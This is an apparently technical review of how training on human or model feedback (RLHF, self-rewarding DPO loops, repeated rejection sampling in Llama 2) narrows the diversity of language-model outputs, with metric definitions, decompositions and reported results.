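The theorems of Ferbach and colleagues and of Falahati and colleagues on repeated selection assume a model that can represent any distribution and learns the distribution of the selected answers without error. Real models do not meet these assumptions, which can speed up or slow down the loss of diversity. Training sets are finite. If a kind of answer has a probability of 0.1 percent, a random batch of 500 answers has a 61 percent chance of containing none of it. A model that exactly matched the distribution of such a batch would never produce that kind again. A neural network might, because it generalises from similar examples and a short fine-tuning run moves it only part of the way towards the new data. In the equations, selection also only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, whereas training can lead a network to produce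 new ones.

Another simplification is that the rewards stay fixed, which they do not in a self-rewarding loop.

The largest gap in applying these equations to language models is that they describe a single distribution of outputs, as if the model answered only one prompt. Selecting among several answers to the same prompt directly affects the diversity of answers to that prompt. Diversity across prompts could stay the same if the judge preferred a different kind of answer for each prompt, or fall if it preferred the same style everywhere. Training on selected jokes may also change how the model writes a wedding toast, because the same parameters produce both, and the theorems have no term for this kind of generalisation.

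## Human feedback measured first: variety within a prompt and across prompts

Kirk and colleagues were the first to systematically measure variety both within a prompt and across prompts after training on human feedback, so their study is the natural baseline for experiments with model judges.

### The models and the two scores

Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, and studied two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned the model on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries, fitted a reward model to the 64,000 human comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model against that reward model.

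The second task was to follow general written instructions. The researchers used already trained models from AlpacaFarm, a project better known for simulating annotators with language models, and chose the versions whose reward model was trained on human preferences. The example answers for the SFT stage came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

The comparison covered the SFT model, the RLHF model and best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks one of 16 answers from the SFT model.

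To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 test prompts at a temperature of 1. Let $y_{i,j}$ be answer $j$ to prompt $i$, and let $D$ be a diversity metric. With $N=500$ and $K=16$, their two scores are

$$\mathrm{PerPrompt}_D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}\big),\qquad \mathrm{CrossPrompt}_D=D\big(\{y_{1,1},y_{2,1},\dots,y_{N,1}\}\big).$$

The within-prompt measure averages 500 scores, each for 16 answers to the same prompt. The across-prompt measure is a single score for the set of 500 answers made up of the first answer to each prompt. The three metrics used for $D$ were EAD, mean embedding distance and NLI diversity.

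### Large losses within prompts, small ones across them

Kirk and colleagues present the LLaMA results for summarisation as charts without exact values. Per-prompt EAD fell by about half, from roughly 0.8 after SFT to 0.4 after RLHF. Per-prompt embedding distance fell from a little over 0.4 to 0.3 or less. Across prompts, all the methods were within a few hundredths, near 0.86 for EAD and 0.76 for embedding distance, with RLHF slightly below SFT. NLI diversity barely differed between the models, either per prompt or across prompts.

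Kirk and colleagues give exact figures for OPT, an older family of Meta models, which they trained in five sizes on parts of the same Reddit data. In the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, per-prompt EAD fell from 0.79 to 0.07 and embedding distance from 0.45 to 0.06. Sixteen identical copies of one summary would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, so this model wrote practically the same summary every time, at a temperature that normally gives varied text. Both measures fell less in the smaller OPT models, EAD to between 0.13 and 0.16 and embedding distance to between 0.12 and 0.15. Per-prompt NLI diversity also dropped sharply in every OPT model, unlike in LLaMA.

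Across prompts, reinforcement learning did not reduce the largest OPT model's diversity. Its EAD stayed at 0.87 and its embedding distance at 0.73. For the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, EAD fell from 0.86 to 0.69 and embedding distance from 0.73 to 0.63. For the three sizes in between, EAD did not fall, but embedding distance fell by 0.02 to 0.05.

Kirk and colleagues say they found no meaningful differences in diversity between the instruction-following models in initial experiments, but they give no figures. They suspect the metrics are the reason, because the metrics suit outputs of about a sentence and these answers were much longer, especially after RLHF. The SFT baseline may also have lacked diversity already, because it was trained to imitate text-davinci-003. Their evidence that human feedback narrows output therefore comes from short summaries of Reddit posts, and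 it is far stronger for variety within a prompt than across prompts.

### Selection and optimization

Comparing best-of-16 with RLHF helps show whether the reward model's preferences reduce variety by themselves or only with reinforcement learning. Both methods use the same reward model, but best-of-16 only selects among answers that the SFT model already gives. On LLaMA summaries, its cross-prompt EAD and embedding distance were similar to or higher than SFT's. GPT-4, standing in for human raters, preferred its summaries to the RLHF model's, so it kept this variety without losing quality. Kirk and colleagues conclude that using a reward model cannot by itself explain the fall in cross-prompt variety.

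The OPT figures support this less clearly. Selecting from 64 candidates gave a cross-prompt embedding distance of 0.71 or 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 or 0.74 of SFT. In the largest model it was also below the 0.73 of RLHF, so there selection reduced variety slightly and RLHF did not.

The two methods also differ in how far they shift outputs from those of the SFT model. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, which limits its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the SFT model to $\log 16-\tfrac{15}{16}$, or about 1.8. The chart of the reinforcement-learning run shows the divergence rising to roughly 15. A fair test of selection against optimization would compare them at equal divergence.

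Kirk and colleagues measured the diversity of best-of-16 outputs only across prompts. A per-prompt score would have required 16 winners for each prompt, each chosen from 16 fresh candidates, or 128,000 summaries. The large losses in diversity were per-prompt, but their data don't show whether one round of selection narrows the answers to a single prompt as much as reinforcement learning does.

They also tried to recover diversity by changing $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. They trained LLaMA summarisers with values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. By the formula for the optimum, a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the varied SFT model. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, training should multiply the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 1.1 at $\beta=1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$. Instead, stronger penalties gave less diverse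 output and generally worse summaries.

Kirk and colleagues do not explain this result, but it implies that the trained models were far from the theoretical optimum, at least at the higher settings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising expected reward, and argues that the loss therefore persists even when developers tune such penalties carefully.

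### How the two scores are linked

Kirk and colleagues describe the fall in cross-prompt diversity as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style of text whatever the prompt. But a loss of variety within prompts can also lower the cross-prompt score, because that score includes the per-prompt one.

For embedding distance the relation is exact. Scale every embedding to length 1, which is what cosine similarity does, and let $m_i$ be the average embedding of a model's answers to prompt $i$. Two independent answers to prompt $i$ have an expected similarity of $\|m_i\|^2$. An answer to prompt $i$ and one to prompt $j$ have an expected similarity of $m_i\cdot m_j$. Averaging over prompts gives

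$$D_{\mathrm{cross}}=\underbrace{1-\frac1N\sum_{i}\|m_i\|^2}_{W}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\|m_i-m_j\|^2}_{B}.$$

The within-prompt part $W$ is the expected per-prompt distance. The between-prompt part $B$ is half the average squared distance between the prompts' average answers.

Suppose $W$ is 0.30 and $B$ is 0.50, so cross-prompt distance is 0.80. If training halves $W$ to 0.15 and does not change $B$, cross-prompt distance drops to 0.65, even though the average answers to different prompts are as far apart as before.

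Answers to different prompts may share a style even if $B$ is unchanged. All embeddings have length 1, so $W$, $B$ and the average similarity $C$ between answers to different prompts add up to 1. In the example, $W$ falls by 0.15 and $B$ does not change, so $C$ rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

If no shared style developed, a model might still settle on a few of its old answers to each prompt, picked at random, and repeat those. $B$ would then rise by as much as $W$ fell, and cross-prompt distance would stay at 0.80. Alternatively, the answers might lose half their random variation but keep the old ratio of prompt-specific to shared content, which is 5 to 2 in the example. $B$ would then rise to 0.61, and cross-prompt distance would fall to 0.76. Distances between 0.76 and 0.80 are therefore compatible with no new shared style, while a fall to 0.65 suggests that the answers have gained shared content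 relative to prompt-specific content.

The OPT figures allow the same calculation, with $B$ obtained by subtracting the per-prompt distance from the cross-prompt distance.

| OPT parameters | SFT: per-prompt ($W$) | SFT: cross-prompt | SFT: between ($B$) | RLHF: per-prompt ($W$) | RLHF: cross-prompt | RLHF: between ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
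| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

At every model size, reinforcement learning roughly doubled $B$, so the average answers to different prompts moved further apart. In the smallest model, cross-prompt distance would have fallen to 0.54 if the model had lost random variation but kept the old ratio, and would have stayed at 0.73 if it had repeated old answers. The measured distance of 0.63 lies between the two, and the same is true of the other sizes. These embedding distances therefore give no clear evidence of a common style. The LLaMA charts support the same conclusion, since within-prompt distance fell by a tenth or more and cross-prompt distance by only a few hundredths.

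EAD can't be decomposed this way, but a model that always repeated the same one of its old summaries for each post would have about the same cross-prompt EAD as before. The fall in cross-prompt EAD from 0.86 to 0.69 in the smallest OPT model is therefore better evidence that it reused wording across posts. The larger OPT models did not show a similar fall.

The decomposition works only for average distances. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) proposes a version of the Vendi Score that separates the variety a model adds from the variety already in the prompts.

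### What each score misses

A model can score high on cross-prompt diversity even if it has one stock answer for each prompt. The largest OPT model is close to this case. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found a purer example by asking 105 models, including releases from autumn 2026, for a single word in each of 96 categories, normally eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95 percent of all answers for trees, "hammer" 95 percent for tools, and "rose" 92 percent for flowers. A cross-prompt score would still be high because these words differ from one another.

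The census compares single-word answers by exact match, so it involves no embeddings or differences in length. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80 percent of the answers. Parikh also compared the models' answers with norms that record what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that both the census and the norms covered.

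The census measures finished models, so it doesn't show how much human feedback contributed. Parikh studied a few open models with saved intermediate versions and found that SFT moved them towards the common answers more than any other training stage did. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that answers to the same prompt are already very similar after SFT in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. Kirk and colleagues' SFT models, however, still gave widely varied answers.

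Per-prompt diversity has the opposite limitation: it can't show whether a model repeats itself across prompts. Suppose a model opens every answer with "Great question!" and closes with an offer of further help. Sixteen answers to one prompt will share those phrases, which lowers the per-prompt score, but the score would be just as low if the model used the phrases only for that prompt. Detecting that the model uses them everywhere requires comparing answers to different prompts.

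Embedding distance may miss a shared template even when answers to different prompts are compared. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to unrelated prompts from 43 models. Pairs from the same model had a similarity of 0.111 and pairs from different models 0.109, so sharing a model's style made almost no difference to the embeddings once the topics differed. Self-BLEU or EAD across prompts would detect a shared template better, provided the answers are of similar length.

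### Similarity between models

A user who finds one model repetitive can try another, but this helps only if the models give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and used an OpenAI encoder to compare the answers.

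Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. If the models had been completely distinct, all 50 would have come from one model. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine-word motto, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in advertising copy for phone cases.

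These measurements compare different models' answers to the same prompt, so they don't show whether one model answers different prompts alike. They also don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the models differ in data and training, and the companies keep many of the details private. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list shared training data, alignment and text written by other models among the possibilities.

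Schaeffer and colleagues question how much of the similarity between answers reflects shared ideas. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of random pairs of answers, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference, though they say it is not a matched baseline. Most of these pairs answer different requests, so any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 percent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That share is two to three times as high, so the stricter comparison still shows some convergence, but much less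 than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Both groups asked models for a metaphor about time, and the concentration in the answers is clear without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 models, and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' original study. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, the river and a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the answers in their own data. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

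Variety can be split into differences within and between models, just as it can for prompts. Averaged over those 12 topics, the mean distance between answers was 0.19 within one model and 0.34 in the pool of all 15. Differences between models therefore added about 0.15, nearly as much variety as a single model provides by itself. Some of the 15 models were from 2026, yet the average same-model similarity across all 15 was 0.805, close to the earlier finding, so newer models had not removed the repetition.

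Neither group could say whether people would give more varied answers to these open-ended requests. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced a small set of answers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also compared judges' scores for such answers with human opinion. They collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, 25 for each answer or pair, and tested six reward models and four model judges, among others. Agreement with people dropped for answers that people rated about equally and for answers they disagreed about. Any imperfect judge would show some drop, because correlations shrink when the true differences are small. But those near-ties matter most for variety, because repeated selection can eliminate one of two answers that people like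 equally well.

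## Self-rewarding models: chosen and rejected responses grow alike

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the self-rewarding loop, in which one model both writes and grades the answers, and reported steady gains in quality. A later experiment found that the best and worst answers in such a loop become increasingly hard to tell apart. This looks like a loss of variety but could have other causes.

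### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times. Each grade was out of 5, with up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a DPO pair, unless their averages were equal. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

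AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94 percent of these comparisons before the first round, 15.38 percent after it and 20.44 percent after the second. Its answers grew to 2.3 times their original length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may have helped it win.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" did not measure output diversity. It mapped the training data to check that the new prompts, written by a separate fixed model, and the trained model's answers overlapped with the human-written data, but this doesn't show how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. The grading instruction gives some reason to expect narrowing. Its fourth point requires an answer to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a judge that applies it to every prompt favours one voice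 throughout.

Later work mostly tried to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which the model also evaluates its own judgments and notes that the early methods did poorly in mathematics.

### The shrinking gap between best and worst

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the training pairs. The main experiments ran the loop for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, graded them with the five-point instruction, and was trained to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest.

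GPT-4o-mini then scored the chosen and rejected responses from every round. Because this outside scorer stayed the same, changes in the model's own grading scale could not distort the comparison. The gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds. The two responses also became more similar in their last-layer features, the internal numbers the model uses to compute next-token probabilities.

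### Why near-identical pairs give little direction

The effect on training follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters $\theta$. Let $\hat r$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, that is, $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. The reference model is frozen, so its terms have no gradient, and the chain rule gives

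$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

At the start of a round the model equals its reference, so $\hat r=0$ and the factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is one half for every pair. The difference in square brackets gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This difference is zero if the two responses are identical.

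A simple model shows what happens when they are merely similar. Suppose the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features. The gradient of its log-probability is then $\phi(x,y)$ minus the average features of all answers. This average is the same for both responses and cancels, leaving

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l).$$

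If the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is $s$, the difference between them has length $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. This length is 1 when $s = 0.5$, 0.45 when $s = 0.9$, and 0.14 when $s = 0.99$.

For a neural network, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound instead of an equality. The difference in gradients is at most $C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two responses. The constant $C$ depends on the pair and the model, so it could grow from one round to the next and offset some of the convergence. The proof also assumes that texts are points in a continuous space, with a one-to-one map to representations that stays fixed during training, but real text consists of separate tokens. "Walk every morning" and "Take a stroll at dawn" may have similar representations, but DPO can still raise the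 probability of one set of words and lower that of the other, in which case the model learns only a choice of wording.

Even these lessons tend to cancel over many pairs. If the judge chooses almost at random between near-equal answers, it will pick one wording in some pairs and the opposite wording in others. Only small differences that the judge rewards consistently, such as length, remain in the average.

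The training signal weakened, but the model kept improving. Wang and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o as the judge. The model's win rate was 5.96 percent after SFT and 10.99, 15.71, 17.08 and 19.69 percent after the four rounds. The fourth round added 2.6 points, more than the third, even though the gap between chosen and rejected responses had narrowed by then.

### Less variety, or a less discerning judge?

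Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to reduced diversity after reinforcement learning and cite Kirk and colleagues, among others, for this effect. The score gap alone can't establish that. Suppose the outside scores of a model's answers to one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the model's own grades have a correlation of $\rho$ with them. The best and worst of seven random draws from a normal distribution are 2.70 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap under the outside scorer is

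$$\text{gap}\approx 2.70\,\rho\,s.$$

The gap shrinks to a ninth of its size if the spread $s$ shrinks by the same factor, or if $s$ stays the same while $\rho$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

The two causes can reinforce each other, because small differences in quality are harder to grade correctly. Suppose the judge's grades equal the outside scores plus random error, and the error has the same standard deviation as the scores in the first round. The correlation between grades and scores is then 0.71. If the spread of the scores later shrinks by a factor of 3.5 and the error stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.27 and the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrinks by a factor of nine.

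Even the spread $s$ measures differences in quality, not variety. Seven very different short stories would have a spread of zero if they all deserved full marks. On a five-point scale, a model whose weaker answers improve will show a smaller gap even if its answers remain just as varied.

Yuan and colleagues tested how often their model agreed with human rankings about which of two answers was better. Agreement rose from 78.7 percent before the first round to 80.4 percent after it and 81.7 percent after the second, which counts against a general decline in judging. But different people had written those answers, which probably differed more in quality than several attempts by one model.

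In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a version of the model without the grading examples. Its answers were about as good as those of the main model, with 30.9 percent wins against 30.5, but its grades typically converged on 4 and sometimes did not follow the required format. The same number of prompts therefore yielded only 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. The judge alone had removed most of the contrast before any self-rewarding round could make the answers more alike.

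Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, an existing model judge, in 6- and 13-billion-parameter versions. With the larger version, the loop's win rate was 3.3 points higher than with the self-judge after one round and 11.0 points higher after three. This widening gap is consistent with the self-judge becoming less discerning, but a judge that was better from the start could also produce it. With the smaller version, the lead stayed between 2.7 and 3.9 points. On the length-controlled benchmark, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, the larger AutoJ had no lead after the fourth round.

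The rise in similarity is better evidence that the answers became more alike. Suppose the qualities the judge grades account for 5 percent of the variance in the features. If an accurate judge picks the best and worst of seven answers, the average squared distance between them is about 15 percent larger than between two random answers. If the judge could then no longer tell good answers from bad, this distance would fall by only 13 percent. A larger fall would mean that the answers had grown more alike.

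This still doesn't measure output diversity. The seven answers to each prompt form 21 pairs, and Wang and colleagues report only the similarity between the highest- and lowest-graded answers. The average over all 21 pairs would measure diversity per prompt, and comparing answers to different prompts would show whether the model had adopted a common style. Wang and colleagues also don't make clear whether they used one fixed model to compute the features in every round. If they used each round's own model, the similarity could have risen partly because the features changed. Their data therefore support the claim that the answers within training pairs grew more alike, but don't establish a specific loss of lexical or semantic diversity.

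One kind of self-reward would certainly narrow the output. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, with no written grading criteria. Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimum of DPO gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent move to 78, 20 and 2 percent after one round, and to 94, 6 and less than 0.1 percent after two. A prompted judge does not necessarily prefer the model's most likely answer, but if its grades partly follow what the model already tends to write, the same effect will occur in a weaker form.

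### Keeping the pairs apart

Wang and colleagues propose drawing the chosen and rejected responses from different versions of the model. In each round, the current model and the initial SFT model both write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen. The current model's highest-graded answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the initial model's lowest-graded answer, or the current model's if that one is graded lower. DPO on these pairs produces a provisional next model.

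The provisional model then writes seven more answers, which the current model grades. If the best of these scores higher than the existing chosen response, it replaces that response. The current model then trains again on the updated pairs, and Wang and colleagues discard the provisional model. Because each round involves two training runs, they compare two rounds of this method with four rounds of the ordinary loop.

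The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. SPIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses an answer from an existing dataset as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. SPIN-Fair is the same except that it uses the model's lowest-graded answer as the rejected response.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
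| Rejection sampling with self-grades | 6.71 | 7.33 | 6.96 | 5.59 |
| SPIN | 5.28 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 6.83 |
| SPIN-Fair | 6.40 | 5.59 | 5.47 | 7.20 |
| Self-rewarding loop | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Self-rewarding loop with AutoJ-13B as judge | 14.31 | 22.80 | 28.07 | 28.94 |
| Rejected responses from the initial model only | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Full method, with a provisional next model | 19.07 | 29.44 | not run | not run |

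The full method reached a win rate of 29.44 percent, against 19.69 for the ordinary loop. Its answers were about 10 percent longer, but it also led when the win rates were controlled for length, with 27.94 percent against 19.92. The advantage varied between models. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 35.90 percent against 18.14, while Llama 3.1 70B gained less than one point, with 33.66 against 32.91.

Using old rejected responses without the provisional model gave 29.06 percent after four rounds and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. This change made little difference in the first round, as expected, because the current and initial models are the same at that point.

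These results seem to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which found that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than the gap. The study used DPO datasets built from answers scored by a reward model. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

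The findings may apply to different sizes of gap between chosen and rejected responses. Even the smallest average gap in these experiments was clearly above zero, and Pan and colleagues agree that DPO has no signal when the two sets of responses have nearly the same distribution. A self-rewarding loop may come close to that point. The gap in one round of the loop also affects quality in the next, because a model that has learned more writes better chosen responses. Pan and colleagues' result still offers another explanation for part of the improvement: the provisional model may help mainly by supplying better answers to imitate.

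### Separated pairs and varied output

A larger difference within the training pairs doesn't mean that the trained model's answers will differ more from one another. It could even mean the opposite. Pan and colleagues show that if chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

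Suppose a model writes half its answers as numbered lists at first and 80 percent after some rounds of training, and the judge now has no preference between lists and prose. In the ordinary loop, lists then make up 80 percent of both chosen and rejected responses. Training therefore has no signal to change the share of lists, so it stays at 80 percent and the range of formats stops narrowing.

If all the rejected responses instead come from the initial model, only half of them are lists. The ratio is 1.6 for lists and 0.4 for prose, so it is 4 times as high for lists. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Wang and colleagues used, the formula raises this factor of 4 to the tenth power, which is about a million. At the optimum the model would write almost only lists, even though the judge no longer favours them.

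Real training stops well short of this optimum, and one experiment suggests that the push can be too weak to matter. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits such as misanthropy did not grow stronger over repeated cycles of DPO on the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct when every cycle restarted training from the initial model. The chosen responses were sampled from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model. However, those runs used at most 160 pairs per cycle, while Wang and colleagues used thousands of prompts and continued training from the latest model.

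Training on separated pairs may also teach style, such as a preference for longer answers. With AutoJ-13B as the judge, the full method's ordinary win rate rose from 31.30 to 35.40 percent between the two rounds, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.61 to 19.87 percent. The model's apparent progress in the second round therefore depended on longer answers.

Training with old rejected responses also doesn't determine which answers become more likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that the loss can reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. If both become less likely, their probability moves to answers that were neither chosen nor rejected in the training data, and these may be more or less varied. Wang and colleagues did not sample their final models to check. The 2026 conference abstract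 of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* adds an extension to reinforcement learning on mathematics but makes no claim about output diversity.

### Rejection sampling with the same self-judge

The rejection-sampling baseline uses no rejected responses. In each of four rounds, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its highest self-graded answers. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 5.96 percent after SFT to 6.71 and 7.33 percent, then fell to 6.96 and 5.59 percent, ending below its starting point. The length-controlled rate also rose and then fell, from 8.73 percent to 9.04, 9.58, 8.82 and 6.63 percent. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the second-turn score fell from 4.14 to 3.29 in the last round.

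Yuan and colleagues also saw no improvement when they added 11,254 answers with perfect self-grades to their fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29 percent of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30 percent.

The vanishing DPO gradient can't explain the decline, because fine-tuning raises the probability of the selected answer even when the other six are almost the same. Wang and colleagues describe the decline as overfitting. It could also come from lost variety or from a build-up of errors in the model's own grading, and benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

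## Repeated rejection sampling: Llama 2 and self-taught reasoning

The decline of the rejection-sampling baseline in the self-rewarding study by Wang and colleagues is hard to interpret because the model graded its own answers. Other developers have run multiple rounds of rejection sampling with a separate judge. Meta trained its 2023 chat model, Llama 2-Chat, with reward models fitted to human preferences. Several research groups have had models solve mathematics problems, then trained them on only the solutions that reached the right answer.

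### Llama 2's rounds and the lost rhymes

Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes five versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons of answers and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For each new version, it applied rejection sampling to the latest model, using the best reward model available at the time as the judge. Meta used only this method until V4, then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on top of it.

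Reward models lose accuracy on kinds of answers they have not seen, so Meta updated these judges between rounds, using annotators' comparisons of answers from the newest model versions. Meta used rejection sampling only on the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. It trained the smaller models on the answers selected from that model, so any habits in those answers entered their training data too.

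Up to V3, each version of the model learned only from the previous version's answers. The model improved overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data, and *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem.

The evidence is thin, because Meta's researchers noticed the loss by reading poems and give no figures for the loss or the recovery. They treat it as a case of forgetting, in which a network loses a skill that its recent training data no longer cover. The episode fits the simulations by Qiao and colleagues, in which small clusters of data vanished when each round's selected data replaced the old data but survived when data accumulated. However, Meta's old answers had already been selected, so reusing them could bring back only what earlier versions of the model had written and earlier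 reward models had scored highly.

Most diversity metrics would not have detected this loss. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how much outputs overlap in phrasing, and twenty-five unrhymed poems can overlap as little as twenty-five rhymed ones.

Meta used self-BLEU to measure how similar a model's answers to the same prompt were. The researchers wrote ten creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and ten factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. They sampled 25 answers to each prompt at 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still lowered self-BLEU in the RLHF versions, much as it did in the SFT model. On factual prompts, temperature had less effect with each new version, until the model gave nearly the same answer even at high temperatures.

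Giving the same capital city 25 times is no loss if the city is right. A reward model should score the right city above any other, whereas many different poems may earn similar scores, which could explain why the two sets of curves differ. But the curves cover only twenty prompts, and they measure only how much the wording varies between answers to the same prompt. They would not show whether all the poems had four lines and a hopeful ending.

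Another of Meta's charts shows how training affects sampling. For the RLHF model, the best of 10 to 100 answers scored highest at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3, and the researchers concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds. One would expect this result if training had sharpened the model's probabilities. Sampling at a fixed temperature would then give the judge less varied candidates with each round.

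*B-STaR* (2024) automates this adjustment for models that learn from their own reasoning. In every round, it uses a small set of training questions (600 for one mathematics dataset) to score the balance between exploring varied answers and exploiting the reward. It then picks the temperature and minimum reward that give the best balance. Preliminary trials also suggested that drawing more answers per question generally helps.

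### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Lambert traces the name "rejection sampling" to computational statistics, where it means drawing samples from a simple distribution and keeping those that pass a test. A correctness check likewise passes or fails each answer, without ranking the ones that pass.

Such training usually raises pass@1, but pass@k for larger k can fall at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two questions in 30 percent of its attempts, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Pass@1 rises from 30 to 50 percent, while pass@16 falls from $1-0.7^{16}$, or 99.7 percent, to 50 percent.

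| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: each question solved 30% of the time | 30% | 51% | 76% | 99.7% |
| After: one always solved, the other never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

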